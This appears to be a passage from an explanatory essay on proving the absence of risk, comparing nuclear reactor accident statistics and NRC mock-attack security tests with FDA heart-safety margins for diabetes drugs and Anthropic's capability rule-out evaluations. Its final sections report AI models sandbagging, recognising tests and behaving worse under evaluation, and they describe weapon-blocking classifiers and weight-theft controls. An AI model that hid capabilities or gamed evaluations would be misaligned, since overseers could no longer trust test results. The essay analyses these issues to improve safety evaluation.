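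The result depends heavily on how accidents are counted. Three Mile Island caused core damage but no major release, so Lelieveld and colleagues left it out, although it belongs in a comparison with core damage rates. A single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence. If the true rate were the NRC's benchmark of one in 10,000, the chance of a record at least as bad as the real one would be as follows.

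| How to count | Accidents | Reactor-years | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every melted reactor, worldwide | 5 | 14,500 | 2% |
| One accident per site, worldwide | 3 | 14,500 | 18% |
| United States only | 1 | 3,700 | 31% |

The benchmark looks wrong for the world as a whole if we count damaged reactors, but plausible if we count accident sites. The Reactor Safety Study's rate of one in 20,000 fits worse, giving only about a 4% chance of accidents at three or more sites. However, that study covered two American plants, and Chernobyl's reactor had a very different design and no full containment building. Defenders of the estimates add that plants have improved after each accident. This is probably true, but it also means the earlier plants had weaknesses their owners had not fixed.

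The record is even weaker evidence for new designs, whose estimated risks are at least ten times lower. By the rule of three, showing at 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in 100,000 reactor-years takes 300,000 reactor-years without core damage. The world's roughly 440 reactors would need almost 700 years to accumulate them. The claim that new designs are safer therefore depends on the analysis, including whether its list of accidents is complete.

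### A defined attacker instead of a probability

The NRC describes the attackers a plant must be able to defeat, which it calls the "design-basis threat", and requires plants to defend against them "with high assurance". Such descriptions have been in its regulations since 1979. It does not ask plants to estimate the probability of sabotage. Past attacks are a poor guide to future ones because attackers choose their time and target and may change their plans if a plant strengthens its defences.

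The regulation's text on eCFR covers violent assault, stealth and deception, including diversions. The exact number of attackers and their weapons are secret. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the assumed threat in the 1990s was three attackers with one insider who could supply information but not join in. The conventional reasoning was that intelligence agencies would detect any larger conspiracy. The agencies did not stop the 19 hijackers who carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001.

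The NRC later strengthened the threat that plants must defend against. World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* reported that the revised rule included attacks by land, water and the internet, and attackers willing to die, but not attacks from the air. A commissioner's 2006 vote, published by the NRC, describes the threat as what private guards "should reasonably have to defend" against. The definition therefore depends on judgements about both what attackers might do and what a company should have to pay for. Stronger attackers may exist, and the government is responsible for stopping them.

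Other rules cover part of the gap. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014) notes that since 2009 the NRC has required plants to have procedures for aircraft threats. It also notes that the vulnerability of used-fuel pools was still in dispute. Designers of new reactors must also assess the effects of an aircraft crash, but the NRC has since given that rule a conditional expiry date.

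### Mock attacks

The NRC stages "force-on-force" exercises to test whether a plant can defeat the defined attackers. Inspectors first spend a week touring the plant, studying its defences and working through attacks on a model of the site. They then write scenarios aimed at the plant's weak points, with advice from military special operations personnel.

The attackers try to reach a "target set", the smallest combination of equipment whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or expose used fuel. The plant has two weeks to object to anything unrealistic or beyond the defined threat. A mock attack force and a group of guards then fight with simulated weapons, while other guards protect the real plant.

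In 2025 the guards succeeded in 30 of 33 exercises, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. In another, they protected the target set as a whole but lost part of it. The remaining two were "ineffective". Two of the 33 exercises took place at a fuel factory.

The failure rate of 6% (two in 33) could be higher or lower than a real attack's chance of success. The inspectors pick difficult scenarios, which would make the figure too high, but the guards know which week the attack will come, which would make it too low. The exercises support the claim that a plant's guards can probably stop attackers no stronger than the defined threat in situations like the ones tested. They do not show how likely an attack is, or what would happen if the attackers were stronger.

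A good reason to keep running mock attacks is that they find problems other inspections miss. In a background paper on the programme, the NRC staff wrote that mock attacks still reveal weaknesses not readily visible in security plans, even at plants that have been through several earlier exercises.

### Changes to the tests in 2026

In April 2026 the commissioners approved a plan to make companies responsible for the exercises. According to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the agency will watch one exercise run by each plant after the current three-year cycle ends in 2028. It will also stop labelling exercises "effective" or "ineffective". Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that inspection hours for the programme will fall from 287 a year to between 149 and 170.

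Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, told Nuclear News that the agency would still choose the target and that companies would make the scenarios more realistic because they know their plants best. He also said that dropping the labels would encourage both sides to learn from an exercise instead of trying to win it. This is plausible because a company that fears a bad grade has a reason to argue for an easy scenario.

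But the company will then be testing itself. In exercises run by the NRC, the agency writes the scenarios with little help from the plant, supplies standard equipment, and uses an attack force that is independent of the plant, although the industry manages it. NRC staff describe these as protections against conflicts of interest. None of them applies when the agency observes a plant's own exercise. The commissioners have asked for a transition plan by June 2028 that deals with any unintended consequences.

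A further proposal, the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), would remove the minimum of ten armed responders at each plant and let plants rely partly on outside forces such as the police, or entirely with the commissioners' approval. Each guard would have to take part in a full mock attack once every three years instead of every year. The NRC estimates that the proposal would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, and says plants would still have to defeat the defined threat.

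*US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), published by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised the agency, says the proposal would let owners "dramatically weaken" their defences. A flexible rule could produce equally good security at plants whose design makes them easier to defend. But it is easy to check that a plant has ten guards, whereas checking that it can defeat the defined threat depends on demanding tests. The proposal would relax the fixed requirements while the agency is giving up control of those tests.

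## Diabetes drugs and the limit on undetected heart risk

A drug company can give its product to thousands of people, give a placebo or an older drug to thousands of similar people, and compare what happens to the two groups. Nobody can measure how often reactors fail by running a thousand of them to destruction. The ability to test drugs directly is one reason why people who want AI developers to carry the burden of proof, as Akash did, point to drug approval as a model.

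### What "safe" means for a drug

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must find a new drug safe and effective for the use on its label before a company may sell it. Because every drug can cause harm, the FDA counts a drug as safe if its benefits outweigh its risks for that use. The Supreme Court interpreted the law the same way in 1979, in a case about an unproven cancer remedy. A chemotherapy drug that makes patients very ill can be safe for treating a deadly cancer, but it would be unsafe for treating headaches.

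The law took this form after the thalidomide disaster. A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. More than 10,000 babies were born with severe defects, often with missing or shortened limbs. In the United States, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, held up the application to sell it because she found the safety evidence inadequate. She had to keep objecting because the law then let an application take effect automatically if the FDA did nothing.

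In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and required companies to show, through well-controlled trials, that their drugs work. The first change meant that weak evidence would hurt the company instead of the public. The second made sense even as a response to birth defects, because nobody can weigh a drug's benefits against its risks without evidence of the benefits.

A controlled trial might well have missed the birth defects caused by thalidomide. The drug damages a fetus only during a few weeks of early pregnancy, so a trial in men and older women would have found no birth defects, however many people took part. In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, under strict rules to prevent patients from becoming pregnant while taking it. The drug was still as dangerous to a fetus, but the claim of safety now depended on preventing pregnancy.

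### What 1,500 patients can miss

In the 1990s, regulators in the United States, the European Union and Japan agreed on how many people should normally take a drug before approval if it is meant for long-term use against a condition that is not life-threatening. The American text, FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), gives a total of about 1,500 people, of whom 300 to 600 take the drug for six months and 100 for a year.

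The guideline applies the zero-failure bound to the last group and concludes that if none of the 100 has a serious side effect, there is "reasonable assurance" that no more than 3% of patients would have one within a year. For the whole 1,500, the same arithmetic gives a limit of one in 500. If a million people later take the drug, a side effect just under that limit would harm nearly 2,000 of them.

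Rarer side effects will probably go unseen. If a drug destroys the liver of one patient in 10,000, there is an 86% chance that none of the 1,500 will be affected. The guideline acknowledges that trials before approval are not expected to characterise events that occur in fewer than one patient in 1,000. Following 100 people for a year also cannot reveal a harm that takes two years to develop.

The zero-failure bound does not help when the harm is already common. Heart disease and strokes are the leading cause of death among people with diabetes, so some patients in any large diabetes trial will have heart attacks whatever they take. The trial has to show whether the drug increases the number of heart attacks. According to the 1995 guideline, a drug that might add to an already high rate of illness could need much larger trials.

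### The rosiglitazone alarm

The FDA approved rosiglitazone, sold as Avandia, in 1999 because it lowered blood sugar. The trials were too small to show its effect on the heart. It became very popular, with more than a million prescriptions in England alone in the year to March 2006 (Kazi, 2007, *Rosiglitazone and implications for pharmacovigilance*).

In May 2007, Nissen and Wolski of the Cleveland Clinic combined the results of 42 trials of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone in *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death*. There were 86 heart attacks among 15,560 patients taking the drug and 72 among 12,283 patients who were not. Nissen and Wolski estimated that the drug multiplied the odds of a heart attack by 1.43 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98) and the odds of death from heart and circulatory disease by 1.64 (0.98 to 2.74).

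*The Blow Up*, a review of the dispute that followed, notes that the overall heart attack rate was 0.55% on rosiglitazone and 0.59% without it, and criticizes headlines about a 43% increase for exaggerating a small absolute risk. That criticism is reasonable, but the overall rates are a poor guide to whether the drug is harmful, because the trials differed in length and in the share of patients given the drug.

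Suppose that a drug raises the risk by half in each of two invented trials.

| | On the drug | Not on the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Short trial | 6 of 2,000 (0.3%) | 2 of 1,000 (0.2%) |
| Long trial | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 40 of 2,000 (2%) |
| **Both added together** | **36 of 3,000 (1.2%)** | **42 of 3,000 (1.4%)** |

The drug looks protective in the last row only because most of the untreated patients were in the long trial, where everyone had more time to have a heart attack. Something similar happened with rosiglitazone. One of the largest trials had twice as many patients in the comparison groups as on the drug, while most of the smaller ones had the reverse. Nissen and Wolski avoided the problem by comparing patients only with others in the same trial.

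Other criticisms were stronger. Few of the trials used independent doctors to check which patients had really had heart attacks, and Nissen and Wolski admitted that reclassifying a few cases could change the result. They also left out six trials in which nobody had a heart attack or died of heart disease, because their method cannot calculate a ratio from zero events. Another team reanalysed the data with six methods, none of which showed a clear increase in heart attacks.

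The RECORD trial, designed to settle the matter, gave patients either rosiglitazone or a standard alternative in addition to their existing medicine. The ratio for heart attacks was 1.14, with an interval from 0.80 to 1.63. That interval is compatible with a 20% reduction in heart attacks, no effect, or the 43% increase that had caused the alarm. Patients had far fewer heart problems than the organisers had expected, so the trial provided little evidence either way.

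In July 2010 the FDA asked a panel of 33 advisers what to do about rosiglitazone. Twelve voted to remove it from the market, ten to restrict it tightly, seven to add warnings and three to change nothing, and one abstained. The FDA restricted the drug, and European regulators suspended it. After independent experts re-examined the RECORD cases, the FDA concluded in 2013 that the evidence did not show a higher risk of heart attack than with standard treatments, and began lifting the restrictions. RECORD did confirm that rosiglitazone increases the risk of heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly.

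### The limits of 1.8 and 1.3

The FDA changed its policy for new diabetes drugs before the dispute ended. In July 2008 it asked advisers how companies should test for heart risk, and in December it published its answer in *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008). Companies were to compare the rate of heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart and circulatory disease in patients on the new drug with the rate in a control group. The risk ratio is the first rate divided by the second, so 1 means no difference and 1.3 means a 30% higher rate on the drug.

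The guidance set thresholds for the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for this ratio. If the upper end was 1.8 or more, the company needed another large trial before it could apply for approval. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA could approve the drug but would generally require a further trial to bring it below 1.3. If it was below 1.3, the company usually didn't need a further trial. The FDA also said that a best estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end was below 1.8.

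To see what this asks of a company, suppose that 20 of 2,000 patients on a drug have a heart attack, and so do 20 of 2,000 on a dummy pill. The ratio is exactly 1, and a press release could truthfully report no difference. But with two equal groups, D events in total and only a small share of patients affected, the interval runs approximately from

ratio × e^(−3.92/√D) to ratio × e^(3.92/√D).

For 40 events, this is 0.54 to 1.86. The trial has not ruled out an 86% increase in risk, so the drug would fail even the looser limit.

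Researchers normally report a harm when the lower end of the interval is above 1, which seldom happens when there are few events. A company that ran small, short trials in healthy patients was therefore unlikely to find a problem. Under the 2008 guidance, however, the same company would fail because its interval would be too wide.

Small trials had been the norm. FDA (2018), a background paper for a later meeting of advisers, reports the heart-related events in all the trials of three diabetes drugs developed before the guidance. There were 40 for saxagliptin, 38 for liraglutide and 18 for alogliptin. Even if 18 events had been split evenly between equal groups, the confidence interval for the risk ratio would have reached 2.5.

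### Why 1.3?

No trial can show that a drug adds no risk at all, since the upper end of the interval gets closer to the best estimate as events accumulate but never reaches it. The company must therefore rule out some particular increase, known as the margin. If a drug is truly harmless, the number of events that gives it a 90% chance of passing is about

(6.48 ÷ ln m)²,

where m is the margin. The table assumes that 3.7% of patients in the control group have an event each year, as they did in the trial of saxagliptin that followed the guidance.

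| Margin | Events needed | Years of patient follow-up | Extra events per 1,000 patients a year at the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 122 | 3,300 | 30 |
| 1.4 | 372 | 10,000 | 15 |
| 1.3 | 611 | 16,500 | 11 |
| 1.2 | 1,265 | 34,000 | 7 |
| 1.1 | 4,627 | 125,000 | 4 |
| 1.0 | No number is enough | | 0 |

The first row matches the design of semaglutide's pre-approval trial, which was to continue until at least 122 patients had had an event.

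Statistics can produce every figure in the table but cannot determine which limit to choose. In 2008, most of the advisers thought a limit between 1.2 and 1.4 reasonable, and the FDA settled on 1.3. A limit of 1.2 would have roughly doubled each trial's size, and 1.4 would have cut it by about 40%. The choice also depends on what patients gain from the drug and what else they could take. FDA officials made a version of this argument when they restricted the guidance to type 2 diabetes. People with type 1 need insulin immediately to stay alive, so a long study of its heart risks might not be practical, whereas people with type 2 usually have several other drugs to try first.

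The two-stage limit was a second policy choice. It let patients have a drug several years earlier, but it meant accepting that those who took it in the meantime might face a heart risk up to 80% higher.

The 95% confidence level is also a choice. If a drug raised the risk by exactly 30%, the upper end of the interval would fall below 1.3 in about one trial in 40. A regulator more worried about approving harmful drugs could demand 99%, but would have to wait for more events.

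### What the saxagliptin trial found

Saxagliptin, which the FDA approved in 2009, lowers blood sugar by blocking an enzyme called DPP-4. Early trials had suggested that it prevented heart attacks and strokes. To meet the new requirement, its makers, AstraZeneca and Bristol-Myers Squibb, paid for a large trial called SAVOR-TIMI 53.

*Saxagliptin and Cardiovascular Outcomes in Patients with Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (Scirica, Bhatt and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial that randomly assigned 16,492 patients in 26 countries to saxagliptin or a placebo. All had heart or circulatory disease or were at high risk of it. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking which pill, and the doctors could adjust the patients' other medicines as they saw fit. A committee that also did not know who was taking which pill decided which patients had had a heart attack, stroke or other listed event.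 Half of the patients were followed for more than 2.1 years.

| Outcome | Saxagliptin (8,280 patients) | Placebo (8,212 patients) | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main outcome: heart attack, stroke or death from heart and circulatory disease | 613 | 609 | 1.00 | 0.89–1.12 |
| The same, plus hospital admission for heart failure, unstable angina or an operation to restore blood flow to the heart | 1,059 | 1,034 | 1.02 | 0.94–1.11 |
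| Death from any cause | 420 | 378 | 1.11 | 0.96–1.27 |
| Hospital admission for heart failure | 289 | 228 | 1.27 | 1.07–1.51 |

The main outcome occurred 1,222 times, and the formula above gives an interval of 0.89 to 1.12, the same as the published one. The upper end was far below the FDA's limit of 1.3. In patients like these, "no increase" still meant "probably no more than about four extra events per 1,000 patients a year". The trial did not show the protective effect that the early trials had suggested.

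But 3.5% of the patients on saxagliptin were hospitalized for heart failure within two years, compared with 2.8% of those on the placebo, a difference of about seven in every 1,000. Scirica and colleagues called this "unexpected". The FDA's guidance had named heart attacks, strokes and several other events to count. It had not named heart failure, although that was already a known side effect of rosiglitazone, the drug that had led to the guidance.

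A trial that met the older guideline would probably have missed the increase in heart failure. If 750 patients had taken saxagliptin and 750 a placebo, at these rates about 26 patients on saxagliptin and 21 on placebo would have been hospitalized for heart failure, a difference that chance easily explains. Even in SAVOR-TIMI 53, the increase did not show up in the broader outcome that included heart failure, because patients on saxagliptin had fewer operations to restore blood flow to the heart. The investigators found the harm only because they had counted heart failure separately.

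Scirica and colleagues warned that the increase in heart failure might be a false alarm, since they had compared many outcomes. Their main table lists 11. If the drug affected none of them and the outcomes were independent, there would still be about a 7% chance of at least one difference as striking as this one. A similar drug, alogliptin, had about the same heart failure ratio in a smaller trial, but the result was not statistically significant. A later trial of a third drug of this type, sitagliptin, found no increase. According to *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes*, the extra risk with saxagliptin had faded 10 to 11 months after patients joined the trial.

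In 2016 the FDA added warnings about heart failure to the labels of saxagliptin and alogliptin. The evidence was suggestive but not conclusive, but adding the warnings was sensible because a warning does little harm and doctors have other drugs to offer patients with weak hearts.

### Harms that appear after approval

After approval, the FDA collects reports of suspected side effects from companies, doctors and patients. These reports are good at revealing rare and distinctive harms. Troglitazone, a drug related to rosiglitazone, left the market after reports of liver failure, which is so unusual that doctors suspected the drug. But heart attacks are common in people with diabetes, so a doctor whose diabetic patient has one has no particular reason to blame a drug. A drug could therefore cause thousands of extra heart attacks without anyone reporting them as side effects.

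Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, shows how long this can take. The FDA approved it in 1999. The next year, a trial in about 8,000 patients found four times as many heart attacks on rofecoxib as on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen was protecting the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib had caused heart attacks or naproxen had prevented them. The 1995 guideline had described this weakness in trials that compare a drug only with another drug.

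The answer came from a placebo-controlled trial of whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events affected 46 of 1,287 patients on rofecoxib and 26 of 1,299 on the placebo. The relative risk was 1.92, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.19 to 3.11, and the difference emerged only after 18 months of treatment. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after about 80 million people had taken it.

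Congress responded in 2007 by giving the FDA the power to order companies to run trials after approval, which the FDA used to enforce its 1.3 limit. The same law required the agency to build a system for searching insurance claims and medical records. These records cover huge numbers of people, but their drugs were not assigned at random. *The Blow Up* describes a study of 227,571 older Americans in which those taking rosiglitazone had 18% more heart attacks, strokes, heart failure and deaths than those taking a similar drug, pioglitazone. Another study, of 36,628 patients, found no difference. Doctors may have given the two drugs to different kinds of patient, and researchers can adjust only for differences in the records.

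### The cost of the trials and the end of the rule

By October 2018, companies had completed eight trials under the guidance, and none had found an increase in heart attacks, strokes or deaths from heart and circulatory disease. Critics argued that the drug that prompted the guidance had turned out to be less dangerous to the heart than people had feared, and that companies had spent heavily for a decade to rule out a harm that never appeared. SAVOR-TIMI 53, for example, needed 788 hospitals and clinics, and *Gliptins and Cardiovascular Outcomes* reports that the trial's organisers had to raise enrolment from 12,000 to about 16,500 because too few patients were having heart problems.

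Besides heart failure with saxagliptin, the trials found other unexpected effects. Patients on canagliflozin had more amputations in one trial, although a trial of a similar drug did not find this. Several drugs protected the heart. Patients on empagliflozin were less likely to die of heart and circulatory disease, and RAPS's *FDA revamps safety testing for new type 2 diabetes* reports that the FDA approved empagliflozin and liraglutide to reduce that risk. According to AJMC's *After FDA Panel Vote, Some See Next Generation of Cardiovascular Safety Trials* (2018), many people thought these findings had changed diabetes care.

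These discoveries are a better argument for large, long trials that record many outcomes than for a limit of 1.3 on a single outcome. The trials might also have discouraged companies from developing risky drugs, but nobody can measure that effect.

The trials were also slow. SAVOR-TIMI 53 took more than three years from its first patient to its published result, and an AI company would have replaced its model several times in that period. Researchers can still use the method for questions they can answer faster, as in the randomised trial of whether AI help lets novices do more in a biology laboratory, but they need an outcome that happens often enough to count.

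The advisers voted 10 to 9 in October 2018 to keep requiring companies to rule out an unacceptable heart risk for every new diabetes drug. Healio's *FDA committee narrowly supports continued CV outcomes trials for diabetes drugs* (2018) reported that most of the advisers wanted changes. BioCentury's *FDA panel backs shifting diabetes CV safety studies to premarket* (2018) attributed the close vote to a confusing question.

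In March 2020 the FDA withdrew the guidance. The replacement, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), is still a draft and sets no margin that every drug must meet. The FDA instead asks for at least 4,000 patient-years on the drug in the final trials before approval, with 1,500 patients taking it for a year and 500 for two years. At least 600 patients must have heart or circulatory disease, 500 must have kidney disease and 600 must be over 65.

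This is much more than the 1995 guideline required, but it would not normally rule out a 30% increase in heart risk. If 1% of patients a year had an event, and an equally large control group had the same rate, there would be about 80 events, and the upper end of the interval would be about 1.55.

The FDA can reasonably defend the change by citing eight trials that showed no sign of the harm. By the zero-failure bound, though, eight clean results are compatible with almost a third of new diabetes drugs harming the heart. The eight drugs also came from only three families, so they are even weaker evidence about a drug that works in a new way. The draft therefore lets the FDA ask for enough events to exclude a "meaningful degree of risk" if something in the early trials causes concern. This provision would have covered muraglitazar, an earlier diabetes drug that its maker abandoned and whose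 trials showed more than twice as many deaths, heart attacks and strokes as in the control group, but probably not saxagliptin, whose early results looked better than the placebo's.

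## Ruling out dangerous capabilities in Claude Opus 4 and later models

Under the FDA's 2008 guidance, a company failed if it had too little evidence about its drug's heart risk, even if its trials had found no harm. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote a similar rule for itself. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which it calls for stronger safeguards. In 2025, the policy also required those safeguards for any model that Anthropic had not yet shown to be well below a threshold. Ruling out a capability means concluding from evidence, with a margin, that a model does not reach the threshold.

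### From a threshold to a decision

A developer first describes the ability it is worried about. One of Anthropic's 2025 thresholds, for example, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Others concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Having someone try to build a weapon with a model's help would be too dangerous a test, so developers use proxy tasks, which are safer tasks that need some of the same skills.

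The most useful proxy tasks for ruling out a dangerous ability are easy ones that a model would have to be able to do to cause the harm. Someone who can't boil an egg can't cook a wedding dinner, and a model that fails such a task likewise lacks the dangerous ability. If the model passes, it may or may not have the ability, so the developer has to move on to a harder and more expensive test.

This reasoning works only if the model fails because it lacks the capability. It may instead fail because it refused to answer, wasn't given the right tool, or had only one try. If a model solves a problem on 5% of attempts, a tester who asks once will probably see a failure, but a user who asks ten times and can recognise a correct answer will get one about 40% of the time. Developers therefore try to elicit a model's best performance before they treat a poor score as evidence of inability.

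Developers also need a safety margin that covers future improvements, because users may find better ways to use a model after its release and the developer may continue training it between tests.

Anthropic has found these steps hard to carry out. In an October 2024 review, included in its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as choosing the best of several answers or letting the model reason step by step. The policy had also called for a margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale, but Anthropic had not designed its tests in one area to establish that margin, and said that its techniques could not predict margins with confidence. It judged the resulting risk to be minimal, which was plausible for the models of 2024, but the company was assessing its own tests.

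### The Claude Opus 4 decision

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the protections its policy called AI Safety Level 3. All of Anthropic's earlier models had the baseline Level 2 protections. The company had concluded that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the stronger protections, but had warned that a model in the near future might.

Anthropic said that it had "not yet determined" whether Claude Opus 4's abilities required the new protections, and that it was applying them as a precaution. It said it would keep testing and might relax the protections if it found that the model was below the threshold.

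One set of protections used separate programs, called classifiers, to check conversations as they happened and block a small class of information about weapons. The classifiers were meant to stop extended help with making a weapon, not to withhold single facts that anyone could look up. Anthropic offered rewards to people who found ways around them, and expected that people would find some.

More than 100 other controls protected the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, against theft. One limited how fast data could leave the company's systems. Because the weights are so large, a thief would have to copy them slowly under this limit, which gives the company time to notice.

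The decision is a practical answer to the "cannot prove a negative" objection. Anthropic could not show that the ability was absent, but it did not have to wait until it could. The policy instead required safeguards to address the uncertainty, and the company put them in place. Its public claim was also conditional on the classifiers and security controls working.

But Anthropic still had to make a negative claim. In the same announcement, it ruled out the need for protections above level 3, so it faced the same difficult question one level higher.

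### Why version 3 of the policy gave up on clear answers

By February 2026 Anthropic was having trouble with a different threshold, the ability to automate entry-level AI research. If a model crossed it, the policy required the company to write a case explaining what might go wrong if the model pursued goals of its own, and how it had reduced those risks. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would have liked. As with Claude Opus 4, it still did work that the threshold was meant to trigger, publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

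Two weeks later, Anthropic explained in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) why it was rewriting the policy. It had expected thresholds to mark clear moments when it could show other companies and governments that a danger had arrived. In practice, models had clearly approached some thresholds, but nobody could tell whether they had passed them. Anthropic concluded that the science of evaluation could not yet give "dispositive answers".

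Anthropic gave biology as an example. Claude models had become good enough to pass most of the tests that the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". Nobody had a good way to find out whether the models could also do the harder work that would make them dangerous.

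Version 3 kept thresholds but relied on them less, and Anthropic revised several of them later in the year. Anthropic now separates the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever its competitors do from a more ambitious list, matched to levels of ability, that it recommends for the whole industry. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as binding. Every three to six months it also publishes a Risk Report, which estimates the overall risk from its models with current safeguards. Outside experts must review the report in some circumstances.

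With this change, Anthropic may have replaced a yes-or-no question it could not answer with a fuller argument that other people can examine, or it may have loosened its commitments just as they were about to become hard to meet. Its own statements support both readings. It said that the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to implement, and cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable governments as "currently not possible". It also said that it could have defined those safeguards to be easy to meet but chose not to. Openly stating a weaker commitment is better than reinterpreting a strong one later, but it gives the public less to hold the company to.

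### A trial with 153 novices

Anthropic had tried to resolve the ambiguity by supporting a laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues, who published the results in February 2026, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt a series of biology tasks with AI help or with only the internet. The main outcome was completing the whole series. Of the 77 people with AI help, 4 succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 others (6.6%).

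The difference is not statistically significant. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives a ratio of 0.79 with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 2.83, so the result is compatible with AI help cutting the success rate by more than three quarters or nearly tripling it.

The researchers learned more by combining results from the individual tasks, because many more people completed one task than completed them all. They estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval is consistent with no effect, but also with worrying gains. If AI help made each of three tasks in a row 1.4 times as likely to succeed, a project that needed all three would be 2.7 times as likely to succeed. The main outcome did not show such a gain, but nine successes in total were too few to reliably show one.

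The trial had low statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. If AI help had doubled the true success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had only about a 28% chance of producing a significant result.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a paper about measuring how much AI helps people with harmful aims, argues that such studies should reverse their usual priorities and treat overlooking a dangerous model as worse than raising a false alarm. It recommends that researchers plan for at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that matters for safety. Detecting a doubling of a 6.6% success rate with that power would take about 1,050 people, seven times as many as took part.

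The paper also recommends that researchers who find no significant difference should not report that as the conclusion, but should test whether the effect lies within limits they set beforehand, as the FDA did with its 1.3 limit for diabetes drugs. The trial of novices would fail such a test even if the limit were a doubling, because the upper end of its interval is 2.62.

The trial still supports a limited claim about the AI models of mid-2025. It makes a tenfold gain very unlikely, and it shows that these models did not enable most novices to complete the work. Anthropic complained that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

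### How many failed attempts are enough?

Tests on the model itself are faster, and developers can repeat them more often. In a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi work out what results such tests would need to produce before anyone could conclude that a capability is absent.

The tester first chooses a success rate, p₀, that would be high enough to matter. She then runs n independent attempts and counts the successes, k. The test begins by assuming that the model's true rate is exactly p₀, and asks how likely it would be to succeed k times or fewer:

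P(k or fewer successes) = Σ C(n, i) × p₀ⁱ × (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to k.

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n attempts succeed. If the resulting probability is 5% or less, the tester concludes that the true rate is below p₀. The test is one-sided because it checks only for evidence that the rate is below p₀. When k is zero, the test reduces to the zero-failure bound, with the model's successes counted as failures.

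Suppose a model's true success rate is 1%, and a developer wants to show that the rate is below 5%. The table shows what the developer needs.

| Attempts | Most successes allowed | Chance that a model with a 1% rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% |
| 153 | 3 | 93% |

At least 59 attempts are needed to support the claim. With exactly 59, a model that should pass will fail almost half the time, because one lucky success is enough to fail it.

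The widely cited negative findings that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi criticised had this weakness. The test results would probably have looked much the same if those models had had the dangerous abilities, though this does not mean that they did.

They also describe how a tester can check the evidence after every attempt and stop as soon as it is strong enough in either direction. When the ability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer attempts on average. A developer who tests many abilities at once also needs to correct for how many there are. With ten abilities and no successes, a simple correction raises the number of attempts needed for each from 59 to 104.

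*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* warns against the same correction in studies of people. Both pieces of advice are right, because the correction makes it harder to conclude that there is a danger in an ordinary study, but harder to conclude that a system is safe in a test for absence.

Someone must still choose the limit p₀. If a model succeeds 5% of the time, the user in the example above who can try ten times has a substantial chance of succeeding at least once. For an ability that a criminal needs to use only once, the limit has to be far lower, and the number of test attempts needed rises in proportion.

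### Models that notice the test

The formula treats each attempt like a coin toss, so it doesn't account for the possibility that a model might deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of December 2025* explains that a model that hid a dangerous ability could be released to the public without the safeguards that the ability would have triggered. It also reports that frontier models can already recognise tests and adjust their performance to resemble that of a weaker system.

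Even partial hiding would weaken a rule-out. Suppose a model recognises 70% of the tests and deliberately fails those. After 59 attempts without a success, the developer would believe that the model's success rate was below 5%, when it could be as high as 17%.

Evaluation awareness is now common, but measurements from late 2026 show that it varies. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations in real use. The test checked whether a model respected warnings it came across during a task. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models' written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of cases in real use.

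These models behaved worse when they knew someone was watching, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, whereas people usually fear that models will behave better. Hsu and Arnesen propose that models guess what a test is for and act on the guess. Models that correctly guessed that they should respect warnings did so 61.3% of the time. Models that thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material did so only 22.8% of the time, because a warning looked like a trick to ignore.

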